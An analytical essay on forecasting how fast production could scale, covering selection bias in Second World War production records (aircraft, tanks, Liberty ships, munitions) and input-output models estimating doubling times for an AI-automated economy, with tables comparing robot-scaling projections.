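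Six cases are too few to show which assumption is better. Rubber and shells are evidence against scaling, because scaling up a growth rate of zero leaves it at zero. Looking directly at growth after the shock is probably safer, because it requires neither assumption. Doubling times after the shock range from 5.4 to 30 months, so the cases differ much more than a range of 1.4 to 2.2 suggests.

### The best of twenty

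Choosing cases by their outcome can produce an impressive ramp rate even if no programme is better run than any other. Suppose twenty governments each order a ramp, and the results differ only through luck. The median multiplier is 1.5, and the logarithms of the multipliers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about two-thirds of them fall between 1.0 and 2.2.

On average, the highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The best ramp therefore has a multiplier of about

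1.5 × e^(1.87 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2

and doubles output every 7 months, while the median ramp takes 20 or 21. A historian who studies the winner will no doubt find things it did well, but in this example none of them explains its lead.

Studying several famous cases instead of one helps only a little. The best four of the twenty typically average a multiplier of about 2.6, or a doubling every 9 months. A longer history makes the problem worse because it contains more ramps, and so more extreme luck. The best of 500 such ramps would have a multiplier of about 5.

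The bias also depends on how much ramps vary. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the best of twenty would have a multiplier of only 1.8. To correct for selection, a forecaster needs to know the spread of growth rates across comparable ramps and roughly how many ramps there were.

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which an outside shock forced up production. This criterion concerns demand rather than the speed of the ramp, and their table includes some slow ramps. But they also needed production figures from before and after the shock, and programmes that fail early leave few of those.

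### Choosing dates, plants and records

A forecaster can select on the outcome without leaving out any product, by choosing flattering dates. Monthly figures for tank deliveries come from Crawford and Cook (1952), in *Procurement*, a statistical chapter prepared for the US Army's official history. They valued deliveries at fixed prices, mostly those of 1945, so their figures reflect physical volume rather than what the army paid.

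| Period | Change in US tank deliveries | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 1942 | $56 million to $169 million a month | 6.3 months |
| January to December 1942 | $56 million to $261 million a month | 5.0 months |
| All of 1942 to all of 1943 | $1,441 million to $1,834 million a year | 35 months |
| December 1942 to December 1943 | $261 million to $102 million a month | falling |

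All four rows describe the same programme. December 1942 was unusual, with deliveries 54 percent above November's and almost twice those of January 1943, perhaps because factories were rushing to meet year-end targets. Denain and Rivière's multiplier of 4.47 is plausible for 1942 but not for 1943, when the multiplier was 1.27.

The starting date matters even more for a single model. *The Production Record* lists how long twelve combat planes took from the start of design to the 500th delivery. The P-51 fighter took two years and the B-29 took four. A ramp rate measured from the first deliveries leaves out most of that time. The list also includes only successes, since every plane on it reached 500 deliveries. The same chapter mentions several disappointing attempts to build aircraft from wood and steel, but none of those models is on the list.

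Choosing a plant raises the same problem. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, made 92.6 million pounds of airframes in 1944, more than any other American plant made in a year. Ford's total for 1940 to 1944 was 123.1 million pounds, so it made at most 30.5 million in 1943. Its output therefore at least tripled in 1944, while the industry's rose by 45 percent.

Ford's output grew fast that year partly because it had started late and its base was still low. The Consolidated Vultee plant at San Diego never matched the best year at Ford's Willow Run plant, but it produced 180.7 million pounds over the five years, almost 50% more than Ford. San Diego was more useful to a country that needed bombers in 1942, but anyone looking for the steepest ramp would leave it out.

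The most extreme way to select a case is to pick a single record. In November 1942 a Californian yard launched the *Robert E. Peary*, a standard American cargo vessel known as a Liberty ship, less than five days after laying its keel. Workers had prepared large sections in advance, so the time on the slipway omits much of the work. The record is also the assembly time of one ship, not a growth rate in the number of ships the yard could build each year.

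Data on ordinary Liberty ships are much more useful. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses figures for 2,458 of them, built between December 1941 and December 1944, an average of 66 a month. It also cites a 1945 study by A. D. Searle, who found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard, so one yard's record is weak evidence about the others.

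### A dataset of 523 munitions

The best protection against selection is a list of every product, whether or not it became famous. Lafond and colleagues came close to this for American munitions. To find out whether producing more of something makes it cheaper, they matched monthly output records with early and late unit costs for 523 products. The *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) gives the number of products in each category, including 12 fighters and 6 tanks, which together make up about 3 percent of the products, and 61 kinds of artillery and tank-gun ammunition.

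Lafond and colleagues report that output grew by an average of 5.2 percent a month across these products. This is a logarithmic rate, so output multiplied by 1.9 a year and doubled every 13 months. That is slower than Denain and Rivière's figures for American fighters, tanks and rubber, but still fast. Output of ordinary munitions seems to have grown almost as quickly as output of famous ones.

The average is a poor measure of how fast munitions production as a whole was growing. For many products, the data run from August 1942 to August 1945. Growth of 5.2 percent a month over those 36 months would multiply output by 6.5. But according to Crawford and Cook, total War Department deliveries were 12 percent lower in August 1945 than in August 1942.

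The way Lafond and colleagues calculated the average probably explains much of the conflict. They gave every product the same weight, so a minor item counted as much as a heavy bomber. If a product was not yet in production at the early date, they started from its first month of production. Output was usually small in that month, so the late starters raised the average through a base effect.

Some failures may also be missing from the growth average. When Lafond and colleagues add output growth to their cost analysis, the number of products falls from 523 to 482, probably because the other 41 had no output in one of the two months they compared. They had already dropped products with only one or two production figures. Both exclusions are sensible in a study of costs, which can only measure the cost of products that were made.

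The larger problem for forecasting is that Lafond and colleagues report average output growth but no median or spread. In the example of the twenty ramps, the gap between the best case and the typical one depended on the spread. The monthly records behind the dataset survive, so someone could calculate the distribution, ideally weighting products by value and comparing them over the same months.

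### Growth across War Department purchases

War Department procurement data give a rougher version of that distribution. The table compares 1943 deliveries with 1942 deliveries, by the army branch that bought them, using Crawford and Cook's fixed prices.

| Branch | 1942, millions | 1943, millions | Multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Corps | $169 | $540 | 3.2 | 7 months |
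| Signal Corps | $441 | $1,207 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| Medical Department | $128 | $305 | 2.4 | 10 months |
| Chemical Warfare Service | $207 | $471 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Corps of Engineers | $651 | $1,388 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Army Air Forces | $5,757 | $12,186 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Ordnance Department (weapons, ammunition and vehicles) | $6,816 | $11,113 | 1.6 | 17 months |
| Quartermaster Corps (food, clothing and camp equipment) | $4,323 | $5,260 | 1.2 | 42 months |
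| Total | $18,491 | $32,470 | 1.8 | 15 months |

The five fastest-growing branches were also the five smallest. Together they made up less than a tenth of deliveries in 1942, so they had little effect on the total. The median branch grew by a factor of 2.2, but total deliveries grew by a factor of only 1.8. For the same reason, a collection of cases that counts every product equally will tend to overstate total growth, even if nobody selected the cases for success.

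Crawford and Cook's tables also divide these purchases into 38 groups of items with deliveries in both years. The median group had a multiplier of 2.0, and half of the groups fell between about 1.6 and 2.8. Telegraph and telephone equipment grew fastest, with a multiplier of 4.4, while deliveries of camp equipment fell by 18 percent. Picking the fastest group gives a doubling time of less than 6 months, compared with 12 for the median. The standard deviation of the multipliers' logarithms is 0.42, close to the 0.4 in the example of the twenty ramps.

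Some of this spread reflects changes in demand rather than how fast factories could expand. Deliveries of light and medium trucks fell by 8 percent in 1943 because the army had filled some of its needs and changed its mind about others. The growth rates of the slowest groups therefore understate what producers could have done, as with aircraft in 1944.

Fighters were close to typical. By the AAF digest's figures, their number grew by a factor of 2.2 in 1943, slightly above the median group. From 1941 to 1944, fighter output doubled every 11.5 months by number and every 9.5 months by weight, while total War Department deliveries doubled every 12.4 months. Choosing fighters instead of the whole programme therefore shortened the doubling time by one to three months.

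The choice of year mattered much more. Total deliveries rose 3.8-fold in 1942, doubling every 6 months, then 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. The 1942 total covers everything the War Department bought, including food and boots, yet it grew faster than Denain and Rivière's fighters.

Choosing the American war effort, and its fastest years, may introduce more bias than choosing famous products within it. Crawford and Cook's figures can't correct for this because they cover only one rich country, where every category of production had the same idle workers to hire and the same powerful customer.

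### Orders that followed performance

A government also selects among plants during a ramp. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied monthly reports from American aircraft plants and argues that the armed services sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver quickly. Strategy determined how many bombers or fighters they wanted, but they could choose the more promising plants for each type of aircraft.

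The production figures are consistent with this. Ilzetzki found a strong correlation across production lines between total output up to May 1945 and labour productivity 16 months earlier. Plants that went on to build the most aircraft had often been more productive beforehand. A simple comparison would make it look as if experience from large orders had raised their productivity, even where the productivity came first.

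This matters for ramp rates because a successful plant can grow partly at the expense of others. Suppose two plants each make 50 aircraft a month, and the government wants a total of 150. It gives all the new orders to the plant it expects to perform better. That plant doubles its output while the other doesn't grow, so total output rises by half. A forecaster who studied only the successful plant would overestimate the industry's growth by a factor of two.

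Ilzetzki tried to separate the effect of demand from the choice of plant. For each production line, he predicted orders from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. If the armed services wanted more bombers, for instance, orders would tend to rise at every bomber plant, including mediocre ones. He found that a 1 percent increase in orders raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was larger in plants that were already using their machines and workers heavily.

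That result is good evidence that selection doesn't explain everything, because plants became more productive when the government asked them for more. But the estimate covers only production lines that operated for some time, since Ilzetzki dropped those that made fewer than 100 aircraft or ran for less than six months. He had too little data to analyse them, which is a fair reason, but the excluded lines probably include programmes that went wrong.

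Lafond and colleagues give examples of short production runs. Lockheed built 16 C-69 transports in 17 months at Burbank, and Sikorsky built 11 R-5 helicopters in eight months. These weren't necessarily failures, since the services may have wanted only a few aircraft, but they would hardly appear in a history of the great production surges.

### Missed targets and slow starts

Even the famous American aircraft ramp missed Roosevelt's targets, by 20 percent in 1942 and 31 percent in 1943. Some new plants were late because they lacked equipment. According to *The Production Record*, Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half.

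Willow Run was slow to ramp up even though it had money and an experienced manufacturer. Ford set up a full assembly line for the B-24 from the start, but struggled to apply car-making methods to airframes. It began production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from them than it had expected. Lafond and colleagues note that Ford also blamed design changes. A forecaster judging the plant by its output would have called it a failure at the end of 1942 and the model for the industry in 1944.

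Brewster, a smaller aircraft company, never recovered in the same way. Lafond and colleagues' data include 302 of its SB2A dive bombers, built over the 17 months to May 1944, or about 18 a month. The navy ended the company's contracts that year. Brewster and Grumman both began using subcontractors in 1939, earlier than their larger competitors, and Grumman went on to deliver more than 17,000 planes. Brewster's record makes it doubtful that early subcontracting explains a fast ramp, as someone who studied only Grumman might conclude.

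American aircraft production in the First World War was a notorious disappointment. In mid-1917, American planners called for more than 22,000 aircraft within about a year, but the first American-built combat planes did not reach the front until August 1918, three months before the armistice. Yet American factories made about 2,100 aircraft in 1917 and 14,000 in 1918, a multiplier of more than 6. That ramp rate is higher than that of any success in Denain and Rivière's table, though the base was tiny and many of the planes were trainers.

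The government built Hog Island, an emergency shipyard near Philadelphia with 50 slipways, to replace ships sunk in the First World War. The yard delivered its first ship in December 1918, after the fighting had ended, and eventually completed 122. A chart of its annual deliveries would show a steep rise from 1918 to 1919, but not that every ship came too late for the war.

Shell production since 2022 is a more recent case of fast growth and missed targets. Denain and Rivière's multiplier of 1.7 for American and European output is high for countries at peace. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but delivered only about half by the deadline. The US Army planned to raise production of 155-millimetre shells to 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, and in the middle of that year it was making about 40,000 a month.

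Missing a target doesn't by itself show that a ramp was slow, because the target may have been unrealistic. Roosevelt set his figures partly to push the industry. Targets are still useful to a forecaster, because officials and companies set them before anyone knows the outcome. Comparing past targets with what producers delivered by each deadline would show how far to discount the next plan, which growth rates from completed ramps can't show.

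### When one success is enough

One reply is that a forecaster who wants to know what is possible should look at successes. A single country that doubled its aircraft output in a year disproves the claim that no country can, however many others failed. The failures may only show that the other countries had worse managers or wanted the aircraft less.

American aircraft production in the Second World War supports the reply. In May 1940, Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. Ilzetzki notes that Kuznets and fellow economist Robert Nathan thought the country lacked the capacity to build them, but the industry built nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. An analyst who had averaged all earlier aircraft programmes, good and bad, would probably have made the same mistake.

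A success shows only that the same result is possible under similar conditions. An eight-month doubling from a base of a few thousand aircraft does not show that an industry making a million can double as quickly, and a two-year surge does not show that the growth could have lasted for ten. A government deciding how fast a rival might arm could reasonably plan around the best case, but a forecast of the most likely outcome, such as a median date, should give failures as much weight as successes.

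One success also doesn't show that many products could ramp up together. The aircraft programme had priority for scarce supplies. In 1940 the aircraft industry bought more machine tools than the car industry for the first time. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, warned that meeting the aircraft goals would take more than 80 percent of the country's aluminium. Only one industry can have 80 percent of the aluminium, so adding up each industry's best ramp would give a total that no economy could produce.

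Whether AI could make the best plants' growth typical depends on why those plants did better. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the factories, and they do not model what a superintelligent AI could add. If the best plants were mainly better managed, as Searle's comparison of shipyards suggests, AI might copy their methods everywhere, and the best case would become a fair guide to the typical one. That would be an advantage over the aircraft companies of the 1940s, which could not find or train managers fast enough. But copying the best plants' methods would not reproduce their growth if they mainly had better luck or got their machine tools and aluminium first.

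## Models of how fast a whole industrial economy can reproduce itself

Industries cannot all get priority for machine tools and aluminium, so a forecast for a whole economy has to include the plants that make the tools and the power that smelts the metal. Some forecasters therefore set historical ramps aside and estimate how quickly today's factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves. Forethought estimates this with a simple division. Binder, who also wrote the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses government data on about 400 industries. Both conclude that output could double in about a year.

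### Capital divided by yearly value added

A factory that cost $1 billion and adds $1 billion of value a year can, in principle, pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it adds only $500 million, it needs two. Forethought applies this reasoning to American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. The ratio is 2.1 years. (The published note gives both figures in billions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down, but neither slip affects the result.)

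Forethought then makes three adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which it treats as a small problem because determined companies have built them faster. Human labour is very roughly half the cost of production, but robots would be cheaper and could work day and night, so Forethought expects the gain from longer hours to outweigh the robots' cost. Finally, it expects superhuman AI to get so much more out of the same plant that the doubling time falls by a factor of two to four, to between 6 and 12 months. Forethought rounds this to "roughly 1 year or less".

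The simple ratio overstates the doubling time in one respect, because it omits what new capital produces before the doubling is complete. If each new machine starts work at once and its owners reinvest what it earns, the doubling time is the ratio multiplied by ln 2, or 17 months instead of 25.

Other omissions make the growth implied by the ratio too fast. Part of value added has to replace worn-out capital, and equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year. Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and freight from industries whose capital is not in the $5.4 trillion, and those industries would have to grow too. The table adds these corrections one at a time. It assumes that 8 percent of all capital wears out each year, and that each dollar of manufacturing value added requires another 50 cents from suppliers, who hold $4 of capital per dollar of their yearly value added.

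| Correction | Growth rate of capital, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | n/a | 25 months |
| New capital starts work at once | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Some capital wears out | 0.40 | 21 months |
| Suppliers grow too | 0.29 | 29 months |
| Workers consume half of value added | 0.10 | 80 months |

The last row describes an economy that still needs human workers, so most of that correction disappears with full automation. The other corrections nearly cancel out, and 29 months isn't far from Forethought's starting point of 25 months.

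Forethought's one-year figure therefore depends mainly on the productivity gain from AI. If AI doubled the output of each unit of capital, the 29 months would fall to 13. Forethought reasons that the best workers produce about twice as much as average ones and the best firms about three times as much. It multiplies these to get a sixfold gain, then lowers that estimate because building factories quickly is hard. But growth depends on how much each machine produces, and a more skilled worker mainly saves labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

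In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that the same gain would be much smaller. Manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile get roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to management and other things AI could fix, which implies a gain of about 12 percent. With that gain, the corrected doubling time would be 25 months. Forethought could reply that superhuman managers would do better than today's best plants, but data on existing plants can't show by how much.

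### How soon a robot pays for itself

Forethought's second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a person and twice as well, so it replaces six American labourers who earn $40,000 each. Its work is worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months.

The price of the robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, their makers have to build a second factory in that year, and one year's robots have to cover its whole cost instead of a tenth of it. If s is the share of the robot's price that pays for the factory, the doubling time T, in years, satisfies

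240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − s + 10s/T)

A share of 10 percent gives a doubling time of 10 months, and 30 percent gives 15 months. The doubling time reaches two years only if the whole price is factory cost.

Forethought raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. This increase is larger than the factory correction requires because it also allows for the difficulty of building quickly. Doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of the usual year or two, which may not be possible with current technology. Forethought then cuts the estimate to about a year or less, assuming that human cognitive labour might make up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. It puts less weight on this method than on the capital ratio.

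Binder calculates that the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. He values its work at about $260,000 a year, close to Forethought's figure, but assumes mass production cuts the robot's cost to $30,000. He also estimates that a server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week. His own figures imply nearly three weeks, since he puts the server's full cost, including the surrounding data centre, at $425,000.

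A robot's payback time can be much shorter than the economy's doubling time. The payback calculation values the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall as robots became common. The robot's earnings also don't produce more steel or electricity unless someone expands the mills and power stations. In Binder's model, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output, so an economy full of robots that pay for themselves in six weeks still takes about a year to double.

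### From an input-output table to a growth rate

An input-output table, developed by the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1930s, records what each industry buys from every other industry. Each column lists the inputs to one industry, such as how much ore, electricity and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. If one also knows how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, one can use a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

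Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine works, and labour is free. Each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tons of steel a year. Each machine in a machine works makes one new machine a year, using 10 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if each industry has 50. The steelworks make 500 tons of steel a year, which the machine works turn into 50 new machines. Ten of those replace worn-out ones, leaving a net gain of 40, so the growth rate is 0.4 a year. If new machines start work immediately, their number doubles every 21 months. Moving more machines into the machine works would not help, because they would run short of steel. A forecaster who looked only at the machine works, where each machine makes another every year, would calculate a doubling time of nine months after allowing for wear.

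For any number of industries, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, A contains the materials and services used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, B the capital each industry needs, and g is the growth rate. In this equation, all output goes into current production, replacement or new capital, with nothing left for consumption. It has one solution in which every industry has a positive output, and this gives the maximum growth rate and the proportions the industries must have to achieve it.

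Binder solves this for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables, and gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year if labour is free and plants keep their present hours. That is faster than the 0.40 for manufacturing alone, even though the calculation includes the capital of mines and power stations, probably because construction, which needs little equipment for its output, makes up a fifth of the model's fastest-growing economy.

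The first part of the series then adds costs one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in months. In the middle column, plants have staff around the clock but still stop for maintenance and tool changes.

| Added assumption | Present hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
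| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New plant takes time to build | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The headline of "about a year" fairly summarizes the fourth row, but it assumes that people consume only what production requires. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, and its doubling times are nearly twice as long. Binder argues that competition would raise saving, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outgrow one that reinvested half.

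These results support Forethought's guess that longer hours would outweigh the cost of robots. Paying for robots and computers adds about a month to the doubling time, while round-the-clock staffing cuts it by more than four months. But the margin depends on robots and computers being cheap. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly, but in the series such an increase raises the doubling time at present hours from 15 months to 25.

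### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The one-year doubling applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, and today's economy is far from them. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of American output to 17 percent, primary metals from 0.6 percent to almost 7 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

In the two-industry economy, suppose 80 of the 100 machines are in steelworks, 20 are in machine works, and nobody can move machines between the two. There is plenty of steel, but the machine works can make only 20 new machines in the first year at their starting capacity. The quickest way to restore balance is to put every new machine into the machine works, which takes 17 months. Meanwhile, the steelworks wear down and steel output falls by 13 percent. The total number of machines doubles after 27 months instead of 21, but steel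 output takes three and a half years to double, because the economy began with too much of it.

Electricity is in a similar position in the real economy. It is already a large industry, so there is little slack to redirect toward it, and power stations need a lot of capital. In the second part of the series, Binder models the transition for 71 broader industries and uses energy production as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy. He keeps consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy takes 2.4 years to double, even with round-the-clock staffing, full reinvestment and no construction delays. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

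In a simpler model in the same part, a much smaller starting investment delays growth by only about seven years. Total output doubles in about five years if investors divert 13 percent of GDP into a new automated sector, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1 percent. The smaller investment is 130 times less, but a sector that doubles every year grows by a factor of 130 in about seven years. The high growth rate from a small base continues in this model because the sector produces what it needs to expand, which was not true of the bomber industry.

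Unlike wartime governments, Binder's imaginary planner gains little from converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of their value would make energy production double only a few months sooner. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which is little use for making machines, and people still need most of what the rest produces.

Binder also assumes a planner who makes no mistakes and follows the best possible path, so ordinary errors, disputes and any delay before investors respond would lengthen the transition. But the transition could be shorter than in his model because he starts from the economy of 2017, and companies may already have built many of the necessary factories by the time AI can do all the work.

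### Changing the methods of production

The first two parts of the series assume that every industry keeps its present methods, with robots in place of people. That is a strange assumption for an economy where labour has become almost free. Companies chose today's methods, which use a lot of durable machinery and few people, because workers were expensive and interest rates were low.

In the third part, Binder looks for faster methods that already exist or once did. Robots need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and making these obvious savings gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months, even with construction delays. Cheaper and less durable equipment would also help. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy grows a billionfold in that time, because for almost all of its useful life it is a negligible part of the capital stock.

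Older methods can also be better for growth. Since 1947, American companies have mostly raised productivity by giving each worker more machinery, which also increased the capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers and modest equipment could therefore be a better model for a robot economy than a mill from 2017 with five workers and far more equipment. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across at least some of the years 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For each industry, the model uses the cheapest method from those years.

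With all these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months. The removal of offices and cabs is the most convincing part. The rest is weaker, because Binder takes economists' measurements of how companies respond to small changes in wages and extrapolates them to a fall of more than 90 percent. His upper estimates of how far engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment are based on judgements by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not measurements. He also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources on the new mix of methods, and he still left out new technology.

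Forethought uses experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made, to account for improving technology. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each of the first three lasts a year. The next three would last six months each, the three after that three months each, and all later doublings would fit within six years of the start. Growth can't continue like that indefinitely, so the curve must eventually stop holding. Forethought also warns that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

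### Chips and human tasks

Some readers of the series objected that chips would be the bottleneck, since chip factories are complex and their equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chip production doesn't account for a large fraction of the physical capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that expanding the industry could compensate for longer lead times. In his model, data centres make up 0.5 percent of output.

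This is a good answer for the long run if Binder's estimate of the computing power needed is about right. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, but his source gives a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. A tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing lengthened the doubling time from 15 months to 25. Extending the same pattern to a hundredfold rise gives a doubling time of about 11 years. Computing accounts for only part of that, but underestimating the computing power needed by a factor of 100 would probably still mean a doubling time of several years, even if robot costs didn't rise. Binder accepts that a very large error would slow growth, though he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

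Binder's answer is less complete for the first few years. The transition model groups chips with other products in a larger industry, so it would not show a shortage of chips alone, as he acknowledged in his reply.

A similar worry is that tasks robots can't do will limit growth. Binder's article answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task quickly, which is plausible for fitting cables but not for repairing chip-making equipment.

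### Construction delays

Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have been growing somewhere else. If working capital produces new capital at a rate of a per year, and each new plant starts work L years after its materials are committed, the growth rate is

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a = 0.8 and no delay, capital doubles every 10 months. A one-year delay lengthens this to 17 months. If better methods double a to 1.6, capital doubles every 5 months without the delay and every 11 months with it. Better methods therefore speed up growth much less if construction still takes a year.

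Factory construction uses materials gradually, so Binder treats the effective delay as about half the construction time, or one year for a two-year project. With that delay for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, round-the-clock production still doubles in 14 months. Present building times are therefore compatible with a 14-month doubling time, but they are harder to reconcile with the four to eight months in the third part, for which he assumes that AI removes regulatory delays and matches the fastest construction yet demonstrated.

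He also counts the time needed to make a piece of equipment but not the time buyers spend in the queue. Manufacturers need about three months to make a large power transformer, but buyers may wait years for one. Leaving out the queue is reasonable in an economy that has built enough transformer plants. But early in a transition, everyone would want transformers at once, much as American aircraft companies all wanted machine tools in 1941.

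### Natural resources

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that GDP can't grow thirtyfold using the resources the economy relies on now, because the world doesn't have enough of them. Thirtyfold growth is only about five doublings, so an industrial explosion would reach that limit within a decade.

Binder agrees about oil. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. He expects such an economy to switch to electricity, which his model suggests would slow growth without stopping it. Assuming round-the-clock staffing and excluding construction delays, the model's doubling time is 11 months with today's energy, 17 with nuclear power, and 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is too optimistic because four hours of storage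 would not power a factory through the night, as Binder conceded when a reader raised the problem.

Metals are less of a constraint at first. Binder estimates that more expensive mining of metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Iron and aluminium are abundant, but copper is not. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, and an economy ten times as large would push them to about 0.15 percent. Near 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it might take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium for most wiring and motors, though these would be larger.

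Binder's estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, so they don't address an objection about one 30 times as large. But the objection concerns resources "of the kind that we are currently using", which Binder doesn't claim would last. The disagreement is about whether companies could find and build substitutes quickly enough, and a model with fixed methods can't settle that.

### Calculated maximums and recorded growth

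Unlike a count of fighters or tanks, an input-output model can address the claim that a whole economy could double every year. It includes the steel, power and buildings needed to make each product without counting any of them twice. It also separates sustainable growth from temporary growth. American output rose quickly in the war because there were unemployed people to hire and car plants to convert, but Binder's growth rate doesn't depend on either.

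The model calculates how fast an economy could grow at most, rather than predicting how fast it will grow. Binder finds that with free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have doubled in less than seven months, faster than that of 2017. The real economy of the 1940s grew far more slowly, because labour wasn't free and people consumed most of what they made. The model's result depends on removing both limits, and nobody has observed an economy without them. Binder cites one success for the method, in which Leontief projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was correct to within a couple of percent. That is good evidence that the tables describe what industries need, but it doesn't test how fast all of them can expand at once.

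*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, is more guarded for this reason. It puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warns that the prediction extends models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. It defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in 2.6 years, which is slower than most of Binder's results. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

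Historical ramps show problems that the models leave out, such as the missing machine tools at Martin's Omaha plant and Ford's slow start at Willow Run. AI might avoid some of these problems, but a model with a perfect planner excludes all of them by assumption.

Wartime investment also shows how unusual the required growth would be. The aircraft industry added floor space at roughly the pace Binder calculates for the whole economy, but the capital of American manufacturing grew far more slowly. This comparison is a poor test of Binder's model because the United States was putting most of its extra output into weapons instead of new plant. A better test would be to start the model from the American economy of 1939, with its actual workforce and weapons orders, and check whether it predicts how fast the output of steel, aluminium and machine tools grew.

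## How measurement choices shift estimates of AI takeoff

Nobody has run that test, and many forecasts of robot production still rely on wartime ramps instead. People interpret those ramps so differently that their forecasts can vary by a factor of 1,000.

### Tenfold growth, five years running

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says he thinks converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps within five years. A commenter compared this with the Second World War. From a quick look at the data, the commenter thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in the first one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. The commenter took this to mean tenfold growth a year for a couple of years, but then projected a rise from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years,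 which requires tenfold growth in all five years. Someone replied that this sounded like a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it.

The commenter was nearly right about the early years. According to the AAF digest, American factories made 2,883 fighters and bombers in 1940 and 23,414 in 1942, an eightfold rise in two years. The commenter's mistake was to treat two years' growth as one year's, and then to repeat it. Output that grows tenfold in two years multiplies by 3.2 each year.

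The actual multipliers for combat aircraft were 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 1.4. The table applies several interpretations of the historical record to an industry that starts by producing 10,000 robots a year.

| Assumed growth | Robots a year after five years |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 1 billion |
| Tenfold in each of the first two years, then doubling yearly | 8 million |
| Tenfold over the first two years together, then doubling yearly | 800,000 |
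| Combat aircraft multipliers for three years, then 2.3 twice more | 960,000 |

The last row makes growth look faster because it replaces the low 1944 multiplier with the higher one from 1943. With the 1944 multiplier, output after four years is only about 256,000. If output grows 2.3-fold every year, it takes 14 years to reach a billion. If nobody can use the car factories, Todd's fallback estimate is 17 years of annual doubling.

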